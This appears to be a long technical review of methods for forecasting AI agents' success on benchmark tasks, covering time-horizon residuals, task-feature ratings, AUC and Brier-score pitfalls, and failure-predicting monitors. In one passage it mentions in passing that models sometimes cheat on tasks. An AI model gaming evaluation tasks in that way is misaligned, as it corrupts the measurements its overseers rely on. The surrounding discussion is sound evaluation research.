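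| Factor | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Close to training data | the task resembles those that leading models trained on |
| No new ideas | published ideas, or ones supplied with the task, are enough |
| Only known approaches | the agent can combine methods whose steps it already roughly knows |
| Short subtasks | every subtask would take an expert less than 5% of the total time |
| Parallelisable | a team of experts could finish in under a tenth of the time one expert needs |
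| Cheap progress check | the agent can get a good estimate of its score as often as it likes |

The test compared these ratings with residuals from the time-horizon curves, averaged over GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It left out METR's shortest tasks, which are trivial for recent models.

Before the full analysis, the researcher recorded the three factors that looked most promising. One identified tasks where progress is easy to check and no new ideas are needed. Another identified tasks that are straightforward or that an agent can solve by improving its work in small steps with known methods. All three had small, uncertain effects, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected.

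The full list of factors did little better. If 25 independent factors had no effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false positive 72% of the time. The researcher therefore widened the confidence intervals to allow for the number of factors. The only significant result in the expected direction was then for "only known approaches", which barely passed on one of three measures of association. Even without the wider intervals, few factors were significant, and some of those had the opposite of the expected effect.

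### Why so little showed up

The small number of tasks is probably part of the explanation. Suppose there are 160 tasks, half of them have a certain factor, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 30 points, all of which is plausible for METR's data. After correction for 25 tests, the factor would have to change the success rate by about 14 points to be significant. A real effect of 8 points would reach significance only about one time in eight. If only a tenth of the tasks had the factor, the threshold would rise to about 23 points.

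The null result is compatible with the earlier finding by Kwa and colleagues at METR that each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. A test of a single factor would usually miss an effect of that size. Kwa and colleagues added up 16 factors, so their scores ranged more widely and the combined effect was easier to detect.

METR's tasks are also too similar to provide a good test. Nearly all are software tasks with automatic grading, so they vary little in how easy they are to check. A feature could matter greatly across all the work people do but have no visible effect in this set. The researcher still believed that agents have marked strengths and weaknesses, and suspected these would be clearer outside METR's suite.

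The yes-or-no ratings are crude, and GPT-5.4 did not see the reference solutions, which might have helped it judge how much new thinking a task required. The researcher checked some ratings and found them reasonable, but the checks were limited. Rating errors make real effects look smaller. If half the tasks have a feature, and the rater mislabels a fifth of the tasks with it and a fifth of those without it, a true effect of 10 points will appear as 6 points.

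Noisy human times may cause larger errors. If a task listed at four hours actually takes sixteen, the success rate of an agent with a four-hour horizon will fall about 27 percentage points short of the prediction, which is more than the likely effect of any single feature. Averaging over four models doesn't remove this error, because all four are compared with the same wrong length. In a piece published by METR (2026), a main author on its time-horizon paper warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

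The residuals also depend on the choice of curve. In March 2026 Alexander Barry found, in work for METR, that the standard curve predicted held-out results at least as well as the alternatives, but that other reasonable curves gave quite different horizons. Cheating also adds noise, because a run in which the model cheats scores zero even if the model could have solved the task honestly.

There may also be no simple pattern. The researcher suspected that several features matter at once and are related in complicated ways. Testing one feature at a time would miss any that matters only in combination with another. For example, novelty might hurt only when the agent can't check its work. Al-Haque and Johnson's results on coding tasks are consistent with this. Decision trees, which can capture such combinations, predicted success much better than a weighted sum of features.

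Something other than recorded length seems to affect many models in the same way. Kwa and colleagues found that when one model did better or worse on a task than its length predicted, others tended to do the same, with an average correlation of 0.38. Shared difficulties with certain kinds of task could explain this, but so could faulty tasks or errors in the human times, which affect the gap between actual and predicted performance for every model.

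The June result is thus weak evidence against very large effects within METR's suite, and it provides little evidence about moderate ones. An interval from −5 to +20 points, for example, would be consistent with both a useless feature and a very useful one. Still, forecasters do not yet have a good reason to add these ratings to a predictor that already uses length.

### Changing a task on purpose

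An experiment can avoid confounding by changing one feature of a task and measuring the effect on both people and agents. Kwa and colleagues tried something close to this with the task of finding a fact in a collection of research documents. They made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and no longer saying which report contained the answer.

| Version | Human time | Success rate of o1 |
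|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Scrambled names, vaguer request | 53 minutes | 50% |

In one task, the original request mentioned the "AR report", but the file was called "ARA report". OpenAI's o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. The task took humans longer without that hint, so a curve with o1's 39-minute horizon and the average slope would predict a fall in success from 60% to 43%. Instead, o1 searched more widely and its success rose by 16 points.

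The two versions had only about 100 runs between them, so the rise could be due to chance. The experiment also changed the request and the file names at the same time, and the vaguer request seems to explain the improvement. A rater would probably have marked the scrambled version as harder for everyone, which was correct for the people but apparently not for the agents.

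## What a prediction score measures

To test whether a feature improves forecasts, most researchers score the forecasts by AUC, which measures how well a predictor ranks successes above failures. But a predictor can get a high AUC without separating hard tasks from easy ones, or without separating failing runs from successful ones.

### Strong agents and weak agents

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, and the strong agent passes eight while the weak one passes two. A predictor that treats all ten tasks as equally hard gives all of the strong agent's runs the same score and all of the weak agent's runs a lower one. The ten passes and ten failures make 100 pairs of one pass and one failure. In 64 of them, the strong agent passed and the weak agent failed, so the predictor ranks the two runs correctly. In another 32, both runs are by the same agent, so their scores tie, and each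 tie counts as half. The AUC is (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80, although the predictor contains no information about the tasks.

Krsteski and Meyer derive the general result from item response theory, where a run's score is the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty. If agent a succeeded on task t and agent a′ failed on task t′, then

AUC = P(ability of a − difficulty of t > ability of a′ − difficulty of t′)

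If every task has the same predicted difficulty, the difficulties cancel:

AUC = P(ability of a > ability of a′)

This is the chance that the agent that succeeded is stronger than the one that failed. It is usually well above one half, because strong agents account for more of the successes. Krsteski and Meyer calculated it and the scores of three other ways of assigning difficulties for their 17 benchmarks.

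| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUC | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty | Pairwise accuracy within benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the agents' results | 0.937 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of the task's benchmark | 0.806 | 0.52 | 0 |
| The same for every task | 0.715 | undefined | 0 |
| Shuffled at random | 0.610 | −0.01 | 0.50 |

Knowing which benchmark each task comes from is therefore enough to reach an AUC of 0.806. Even assigning difficulties to tasks at random scores well above 0.5, though it scores lower than giving every task the same difficulty, because the random values sometimes outweigh real differences in the agents' ability.

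The same thing happens within a single benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues got an AUC of 0.718 by using each agent's average success rate on other tasks as the prediction, and 0.945 by using task difficulties fitted to the results. A predictor that scores 0.80 is just over a third of the way from the first score to the second. The problem doesn't affect the AUC of 0.863 that Al-Haque and Johnson reported, because all their runs used one agent.

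Krsteski and Meyer recommend measures that leave out the agents, such as the rank correlation between tasks' predicted and fitted difficulties. This correlation isn't enough on its own, because some benchmarks are harder than others, and predicting the benchmark's average difficulty for every task in it already gives 0.52. They therefore standardise the difficulties by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that knowing a task's benchmark no longer helps the prediction.

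The other measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of task pairs from the same benchmark that the predictor puts in the right order. If the predicted order is A, B, C, D, E and the true order is A, C, B, E, D, eight of the ten pairs are right and the accuracy is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5. A tie counts as wrong, which is why the table contains zeros.

These measures suit a benchmark designer who wants to rank draft tasks, but using them means accepting the fitted difficulties as correct, including any part that comes from broken tests. They also can't show how likely a particular agent is to pass. AUC is still useful for that if researchers report the constant-difficulty score next to it or calculate AUC separately for each agent.

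### Hard tasks and failing runs

A second problem remains even when studying one agent at a time, because a predictor can have a high AUC without distinguishing a task's failed runs from its successful ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two Django bugs that one agent attempted ten times each. It fixed the first bug nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUC is 0.5, because all ten runs have the same score.

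In this example, 18 of the 100 pairs compare two runs of the same task. The share is far smaller in a real benchmark, because doubling the number of tasks doubles the same-task pairs but quadruples the total. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call one model's attempts at one task a unit. In their main data, over 99.93% of the pairs compared runs from different units. If w is the share of pairs from the same unit, then

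pooled AUC = w × (AUC within units) + (1 − w) × (AUC across units)

In one set of 5,000 runs, w was 0.00068. If a predictor went from guessing to perfectly telling apart runs of the same task, its pooled AUC on this set would rise by about 0.0003.

A forecast made before the run gives the same score to every attempt by one agent at one task, so its within-task AUC is always 0.5. This is fine for a forecast of task difficulty but would be a serious fault in a monitor, which watches an agent at work and warns when the run is likely to fail. Several published monitors report AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94, which are less impressive when compared with the last row of this table. The table's data come from 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models.

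| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only the unit's failure rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |

For the Llama models, which are fairly weak agents, the signal within a task grows as the run goes on. For a stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth. Among 17 models on another benchmark, the AUC for predicting failure was 0.83 for the weakest model and at or below chance for the two strongest. Most early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested, including some that read the model's internal activations, scored 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. Their test of activations on one model could only detect an AUC of about 0.554 or higher, so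 a smaller effect may exist.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, reached the same result with 147,002 runs, although 67,074 of these are the Qwen3-Coder runs from the other study. They trained some of their predictors specifically to compare runs of the same task. After 20,000 tokens, the within-task AUC was still about 0.50. By then, 88% of the Qwen3-Coder runs had run a test and 33% had edited code, so a monitor had a fair amount of the agents' work to read.

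The pattern also appears in mathematics problems solved without tools. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) rebuilt a predictor that reads a model's internal state after four tokens of its answer. Its AUC was 0.849 when problems were pooled, but 0.496 within problems. Bulut also points out that a study with one attempt per problem has no same-problem pairs, so its AUC cannot show whether a predictor has learned anything about the attempt. Other measures may contain some signal within problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that a score based on the model's certainty about each token ranked right answers above wrong ones 58% of the time within a question, compared with 80% across questions.

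### Where to spend and when to stop

Someone with many tasks and a limited budget can use a forecast of task difficulty to choose which to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this with recorded runs of 500 SWE-bench tasks. At each step, a policy picked an unsolved task, drew one of its recorded runs at random and subtracted that run's tokens from the budget. With a budget of 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53 of them. Picking the task with the best estimated chance of success per token solved 162, and a policy using the true success rates solved 173. The estimates started from another model's results and changed as outcomes came in.

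These figures are somewhat inflated because the policy also knew each task's average cost. It does well by attempting cheap, easy tasks first, which doesn't help someone who needs one particular hard task done. Estimates borrowed from another model can also be misleading. In a second set of runs, the policy solved 46 tasks when it started from another model's record and 53 when it started with no estimates.

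Stopping runs early was much less useful. When the researchers added a real monitor that could stop a run after five turns, the policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer of 250 tasks, though the difference could be due to chance. In simulations with monitors of different accuracy, stopping helped only when the within-task AUC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens. The thresholds will differ for other benchmarks and budgets, but early monitors fall far below them.

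A monitor must be very accurate because a false alarm throws away useful work. Suppose a run may use 75,000 tokens and a monitor stops it at 20,000. The new run has only 55,000 left and must explore the repository again. Srinivasan and colleagues compared restarting runs with letting them continue, under 224 combinations of budget and alarm threshold. In 216 of them, continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost.

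Srinivasan and colleagues' monitor beat restarting at random by up to 2 percentage points, but they traced nearly all of the gain to the monitor restarting fewer runs on easy tasks. Its choices between runs of the same task changed the success rate by between −0.11 and +0.24 points. The gain is therefore weak evidence that it could recognise failing runs, and a comparison with random restarting can mislead in the same way as a pooled AUC.

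Stopping a run may still help if it happens later and the next run keeps the work already done. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an earlier system, FailFast–RestartSmart, that saved 15 to 20% of tokens when its designers set it to raise few false alarms. In a more aggressive setting, passing the stopped run's edits to its replacement raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%.

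### Checking the probabilities

Choosing a task by its expected success per token requires a probability, but AUC measures only how well the forecasts rank tasks. The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities themselves are. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better.

Suppose five tasks have forecast chances of passing of 0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and only the first and third pass. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.5625, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.19. Dividing every forecast by ten leaves the AUC at 0.83 but raises the Brier score to 0.34.

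A Brier score needs a baseline as much as an AUC does. If a share p of runs pass, forecasting p every time gives a score of p(1 − p). That is 0.24 for the five tasks, but only 0.09 on a benchmark where 90% of runs pass, so a low score may just mean that the benchmark is easy. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) therefore also reports the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (p(1 − p))

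The five forecasts have a skill of 1 − 0.1865/0.24, or 0.22. A skill of zero means the forecasts are no better than always forecasting the average. Al-Haque and Johnson's predictor estimated the chance that at least one run would succeed, which happened on 67.5% of tasks. Its Brier score was 0.129, so its skill was about 0.41.

A reliability curve shows where forecasts go wrong. Researchers group forecasts of similar size and plot the share of passes in each group against the average forecast. If the forecasts are accurate, the curve follows the diagonal. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) plots these curves for three models that forecast success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and all three curves fall below the diagonal. GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished solutions an average 73% chance of passing, but 35% passed.

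Errors of this kind are easy to correct if there are past results to fit a correction to. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard correction reduced the average gap to the diagonal from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction can't make the forecasts better at separating passes from failures, and their AUC was only 0.58.

In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) found that a model's stated confidence, even after correction, scored barely better than a constant forecast of the average success rate. They studied 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and used the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. The log score heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a forecast of 0.99 for a run that fails scores −4.6. Most of the model's forecasts were 0.90 or higher. Correcting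 them raised the average log score by 5.67 but changed the AUC by only 0.01. The corrected forecasts' average log score was 0.008 higher than the constant forecast's.

A monitor can raise the AUC without improving the Brier score. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared predictors on 6,727 runs by 17 models. A predictor that used only a unit's other runs had a Brier score of 0.103, and one that used only the current run had a score of 0.211. Using both raised the pooled AUC from 0.894 to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103.

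### The limit set by chance

If an agent sometimes passes a task and sometimes fails it, no forecast made before a run can be perfect. The best possible forecast is the agent's true success rate on the task, q, which has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). The table shows this limit for one agent on three invented benchmarks, each with two equal-sized groups of tasks.

| True success rates of the two groups | Best AUC | Best Brier score |
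|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |

The pair of Django bugs matches the second row, where 0.90 is the highest AUC that any forecast made before the runs could be expected to achieve. An AUC of 0.70 would be poor on the second benchmark but the best achievable on the third.

In practice, the limit on a prediction score depends on how many tasks have middling success rates. Only 17.7% of Al-Haque and Johnson's tasks had both passes and failures, which suggests a high limit. But the tasks averaged fewer than five runs each, and an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass it five times in a row 59% of the time, so some of the tasks that had the same result on every run probably didn't have certain outcomes.

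The limit also depends on what counts as the outcome. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, includes several attempts per agent at each task. Ge and colleagues first scored predictions against the majority result, which averages out some of the luck. When they scored each attempt separately, the AUC of task difficulties fitted to the results dropped by about 0.02.

Estimating the limit takes repeated runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made two estimates for Tau2-Bench, using 18 combinations of model, setup and type of task. A predictor that used each unit's observed failure rate had a median AUC of 0.954. This is too high, because the rate includes the run being predicted. Leaving that run out gave a median of 0.855, which is probably too low, because each unit had only about four runs, leaving three to estimate the rate. A predictor with an AUC of 0.85 on Tau2-Bench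 could be almost as good as possible or have considerable room to improve, and telling which would take more runs of each task.

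## How well predictors work on new tasks and new benchmarks

Forecasts are most useful for tasks that no agent has attempted. Researchers simulate this by holding out some of a benchmark's tasks, or a whole benchmark. When they hold out some tasks, the predictor can still learn from the rest of the benchmark. When they hold out the whole benchmark, it has to rely on data from other benchmarks, like a firm that estimates its next project from another firm's records because it can't use its own.

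Ge and colleagues ran both tests on four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and GSO, in which an agent has to make a program almost as fast as an expert's version.

### From ratings to a forecast

Their method has four steps:

1. Fit an item response model to the results of past agents, which gives every task a difficulty.
2. Turn each task into numbers. Either a judge model rates the task on written scales, or an open language model reads the task with its reference solution and supplies an embedding, a long list of numbers taken from the model's internal state.
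3. Find the weights on these numbers that best reproduce the fitted difficulties. Ge and colleagues use ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights.
4. Apply the weights to a new task to predict its difficulty, and compare that with the agent's ability.

The last step uses the familiar formula, with ability split in two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − predicted difficulty)))

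On this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33 and the scaffold mini-SWE-agent has −0.46, so the agent's total ability is 2.87. Suppose the regression used only three features, with invented weights of 0.8 for solution complexity, 0.5 for atypicality and 0.4 for debugging complexity, and a constant of −4. A task rated 3, 2 and 4 on those features would have a predicted difficulty of −4 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 1.6 = 1.0. The agent's ability exceeds that difficulty by 1.87, so its predicted chance of success would be 1/(1 + exp(−1.87)), or 87%.

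The real predictor uses 15 features. All are scored from 1 to 5 except the solution hint (0 to 3) and the likelihood of similar issues (yes or no). The last column marks the features that measure novelty, depth or dependency.

| Feature | Meaning of the highest rating | Expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Solution hint | the description gives the exact solution | |
| Domain knowledge | the task needs obscure or highly specialised knowledge | |
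| Logical reasoning | the task needs deep reasoning about how the system behaves | depth, loosely |
| Atypicality | the task is of a rare or new kind | novelty |
| Verification difficulty | it is very hard to tell whether a solution is correct | |
| Error specificity | the report gives the exact error | |
| Debugging complexity | finding the cause takes deep investigation | |
| Codebase scope | the problem has implications for the whole system | dependency |
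| Similar issue likelihood | the bug is of a common type with known solutions | novelty (reversed) |
| Side-effect risk | a fix could easily disturb other behaviour | dependency |
| Test coverage of edge cases | the tests cover unusual inputs thoroughly | |
| Solution complexity | the fix changes the architecture or involves subtle cases | dependency |
| Codebase scale | the project has more than 10,000 files | |
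| Fix localization | the whole fix lies in one function | dependency (reversed) |
| Language complexity | the code mixes languages or needs unusual tools | |

The features hardly capture depth. The middle level of logical reasoning mentions several steps, but no feature counts the steps or records how long the task would take a person.

GPT-5.4 rated codebase scale, fix localization and language complexity after exploring each project with a command line. It was told not to solve the task. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the other 12 ratings. It saw the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, so even its atypicality rating may reflect how unusual the solution is.

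### Results on held-out tasks and benchmarks

The table compares the AUC of each kind of predictor with a baseline and a ceiling. For held-out tasks, the baseline is the agent's average success rate on the other tasks. The ceiling uses difficulties fitted to all the results, including the held-out ones.

| Held out | Baseline | Embeddings | Judged features | Both | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
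| Tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks from SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks from GSO | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.767 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

On new SWE-bench Verified tasks, the combined predictor closes 54% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, but only 30 to 41% on the other three benchmarks. Still, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that 0.841 is within the range reported for monitors that observe the agent as it works.

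The judged features scored 0.743 when some of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were held out and 0.696 when all of them were. The baseline fell further, from 0.656 to 0.571. It has no information about individual tasks in either test, so much of the loss may come from knowing less about the agents, whose abilities had to be estimated from other benchmarks. The two tests also cover somewhat different agents, because the test that holds out the whole benchmark excludes any agent whose model or scaffold appears only in that benchmark.

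The gain over the baseline on the unseen benchmark, 0.125, is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The baseline here is each model's raw success rate on the other benchmarks, which overestimates the ability of a model that has attempted only easy ones. Item response theory corrects for this, so some of the gain may come from better estimates of ability. Comparing the results with those of a predictor that uses the fitted abilities but assigns every task the same difficulty would show how much the ratings contribute.

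Embeddings slightly improve most predictions for new tasks but worsen predictions for new benchmarks when added to the judged features. One likely reason is that they capture wording specific to a benchmark, which helps only on tasks from that benchmark.

Two choices may make the judged features look better than they are. Ge and colleagues picked the 15 features by hand from 28 because they were consistently useful across the benchmarks, so the held-out benchmarks were not entirely unseen. They also picked the judge by comparing results. With GPT-5.4 in place of Claude Opus 4.6 as the main judge, the combined predictor's AUC on new GSO tasks fell from 0.804 to 0.701, below the baseline. On the other three benchmarks, the choice of judge changed the AUC by at most 0.02.

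### Without the reference solution

A benchmark designer can give the judge all the information about a task, but someone with a live bug has only the problem statement and the repository. Ge and colleagues measured the difference this makes by adding one source of information at a time. At each stage, the judge rated the tasks again using only the sources added so far. The predictor used the 15 features with the largest weights, which is why the last row differs slightly from the earlier results.

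| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about the task (baseline) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The predictor keeps about 62% of its gain over the baseline on real bugs like those in SWE-bench Verified, but none of it on GSO, where the tasks are to make code faster. A request to speed up a function may give little indication of how hard that will be, which becomes clear only from the expert's solution.

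On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, the problem statement predicts nearly as well as all the sources of information combined. That may be partly because the judge also saw the benchmark's own difficulty label for each task (easy, medium or hard), so it could reuse a person's forecast.

The sources also overlap. For example, the tests often reveal what the solution has to do. Removing only the reference solution from the full set lowers the AUC on SWE-bench Verified by 0.012, and removing only the tests or only the repository lowers it even less.

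Adding ratings of the repository to the problem statement improves prediction by only 0.003 to 0.017, whereas repository features alone reached 0.839 in Al-Haque and Johnson's results. The small gain here is consistent with the suspicion that their predictor partly recognised individual repositories by their exact file counts, which ratings from 1 to 5 don't include.

Ge and colleagues report accuracy by source of information rather than by feature, so their results don't show whether novelty or dependency contributes more. Even a high weight on one of them would not show this, since harder tasks tend to get high ratings on several scales at once.

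### Seventeen benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer tested whether prediction also works outside coding. Their 17 benchmarks include tests of web browsing, office work, cybersecurity and competition mathematics, and their 497 agents combine 216 models with 90 scaffolds. They derived features from descriptions of the task, its environment and the actions available to the agent, without using reference solutions, so the method could be applied to a task that nobody has done yet.

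Most of the new features come from entropy, which measures how uncertain a small model is as it processes Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning about a task. Entropy plotted along the text forms a curve that rises where the text is hard to predict.

Averaging the entropy curve discards its shape. Suppose entropy falls from 1.2 to 0.8 to 0.4 over three parts of one text, and rises from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.2 in another. Both average 0.8, but the next word gets harder to predict as the second text goes on. More context normally makes the next word easier to predict, so a late rise in entropy may mark an unexpected condition that makes the task hard. Krsteski and Meyer therefore added measures of the curve's spread and shape, such as its slope and its average over the first and last tenths of the text. These measures improved predictions for familiar benchmarks without worsening predictions for unseen ones.

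Their main results are rank correlations between predicted and fitted difficulty, after removing differences between benchmarks.

| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the descriptions | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Full set | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The full feature set adds entropy from four more models, disagreements among the five models, facts about the benchmark and the structure of the descriptions. Adding models helped on familiar benchmarks, but on unseen ones the correlation went up and down as models were added. Embeddings were almost useless on unseen benchmarks. Ge and colleagues' embeddings, which also covered the reference solution, still beat the baseline on the unseen benchmarks they tested.

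A correlation is easier to judge as the share of task pairs put in the right order, which would be 50% with guessing. If predicted and fitted difficulties together follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.399 corresponds to about 64% of pairs and 0.225 to about 58%. Krsteski and Meyer measured this share directly in another comparison, where ridge regression did slightly better. It ordered 67.8% of pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.454, and 59.7% on unseen ones, with a correlation of 0.277.

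Given two draft tasks from a benchmark with past results, the predictor picks the harder one about two times in three. For a new benchmark, it does so about three times in five. Many of those pairs are close in difficulty, so the predictor should be more accurate than these averages for a designer who only wants to separate the hardest tasks from the easiest.

The correlations for unseen benchmarks also varied widely, with a mean of 0.277 and a standard deviation of 0.259. This suggests that the correlation was near zero or negative on a few benchmarks. A designer can't know in advance whether a new benchmark will be one of them.

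More flexible methods did not do better on new benchmarks. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.475 on familiar benchmarks but only 0.130 on unseen ones, while linear regression reached 0.451 and 0.295. Al-Haque and Johnson found that decision trees beat a weighted sum by a wide margin, but they tested only on tasks from the same collections they trained on, so some of that advantage might disappear on a new benchmark.

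These correlations can't be compared directly with Ge and colleagues' AUCs, though they look much weaker. An AUC over many agents partly measures how well a predictor separates strong agents from weak ones, and Ge and colleagues' judge usually had the solution. Krsteski and Meyer also didn't try ratings like the 15 above. Such ratings might improve their results on unseen benchmarks, since the ratings transferred better than embeddings in coding.

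### Fixed scales for what a task demands

Item response theory estimates a task's difficulty relative to the agents in the data. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) instead rate questions on fixed scales that don't depend on any model's results. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover atypicality and volume. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess. For example, guessing correctly is much easier on a question with four options than on one with a blank to fill in.

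Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to "5+", with a written description and three examples for each level. In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues aimed for roughly one person in 1,000 to be able to answer questions at level 4, and one in 10,000 at level 5. They have not checked this rule of thumb against people's results.

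GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 cases, three people to a case, and discussed their larger disagreements in a Delphi meeting to reach a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

Atypicality corresponds to novelty, and volume to task length. *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's website from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, defines atypicality as how uncommon a task is, or how unlikely it is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. Volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to complete the task. Above the lowest levels, each extra level means the task takes ten times as long, and level 5 starts at 16 hours.

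Rating volume separately from the other demands avoids confusing a long task with one that requires more skill. Ten simple additions marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one addition, but they require no more skill at arithmetic. However, both ratings are GPT-4o's judgments from the text. Nobody timed people on the questions or searched training data for them, so the ratings could reflect any misconceptions GPT-4o has about what is common or quick.

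Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of 15 models, using only the demand ratings and the guessing measure. The average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unseen tasks and 0.75 on unseen benchmarks. The average gap between predicted and observed success rates stayed small, growing from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.04 across the same three settings. They also trained a language model to predict success from the questions' text. Its AUC matched the random forests' on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks and much further on unseen benchmarks. It took about a million times as long to train.

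Differences between benchmarks can inflate these AUCs, though differences between strong and weak models can't, because each model has its own predictor. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 27% on a set of chemistry questions to 98.9% on date arithmetic, so a predictor could do well just by recognising the type of question. The AUCs therefore don't show how well the ratings would rank questions within one benchmark, which is what Krsteski and Meyer measured.

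Microsoft is one of the institutions behind the work, and its summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That number is less informative than an AUC because it depends on how often the model succeeds. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate for o1.

These results come from models that answered questions in text, without tools, and not from agents. No scale covers tool use or keeping the parts of a solution consistent. Zhou and colleagues say that others could extend the method to agents, and Microsoft mentions robots and systems that handle images, but both describe future work. The ratings transfer well to unseen benchmarks, which is encouraging for agents, but this has yet to be tested on them.

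### Whether the weights last

A predictor trained on today's models will be useful for next year's models only if the same features still make tasks hard. None of the three studies tested this. Krsteski and Meyer used agents from 2023 to 2026, but they held out tasks and benchmarks rather than the newer models. Zhou and colleagues train a new predictor for each model.

Ge and colleagues held out agents and predicted the results of new pairings of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified with an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used each task's average success rate among other agents. But each model and scaffold had already appeared in the data in other pairings, and the tasks had known difficulties. The method can't make a forecast for a model with no results. Even with a few results to estimate a new model's ability, the forecast assumes that the old weights still apply.

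There is reason to doubt that weights fitted to older models will hold for newer ones. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while models trained to reason at length before answering gain most in logic, abstraction and understanding other minds. Such training makes logical demands matter less relative to knowledge. Suppose each point of logical reasoning added 0.8 to a task's difficulty for older models but adds only 0.4 for newer ones. The old weights would then overstate the difference in difficulty between a task rated 1 and a task rated 5 by 1.6 units, enough to turn a true 83% chance of success on the harder task into a forecast of 50%. Adjusting the new model's ability can't correct this, because it moves both forecasts in the same direction. Recalibrating only the constant A in COCOMO II has the same limitation.

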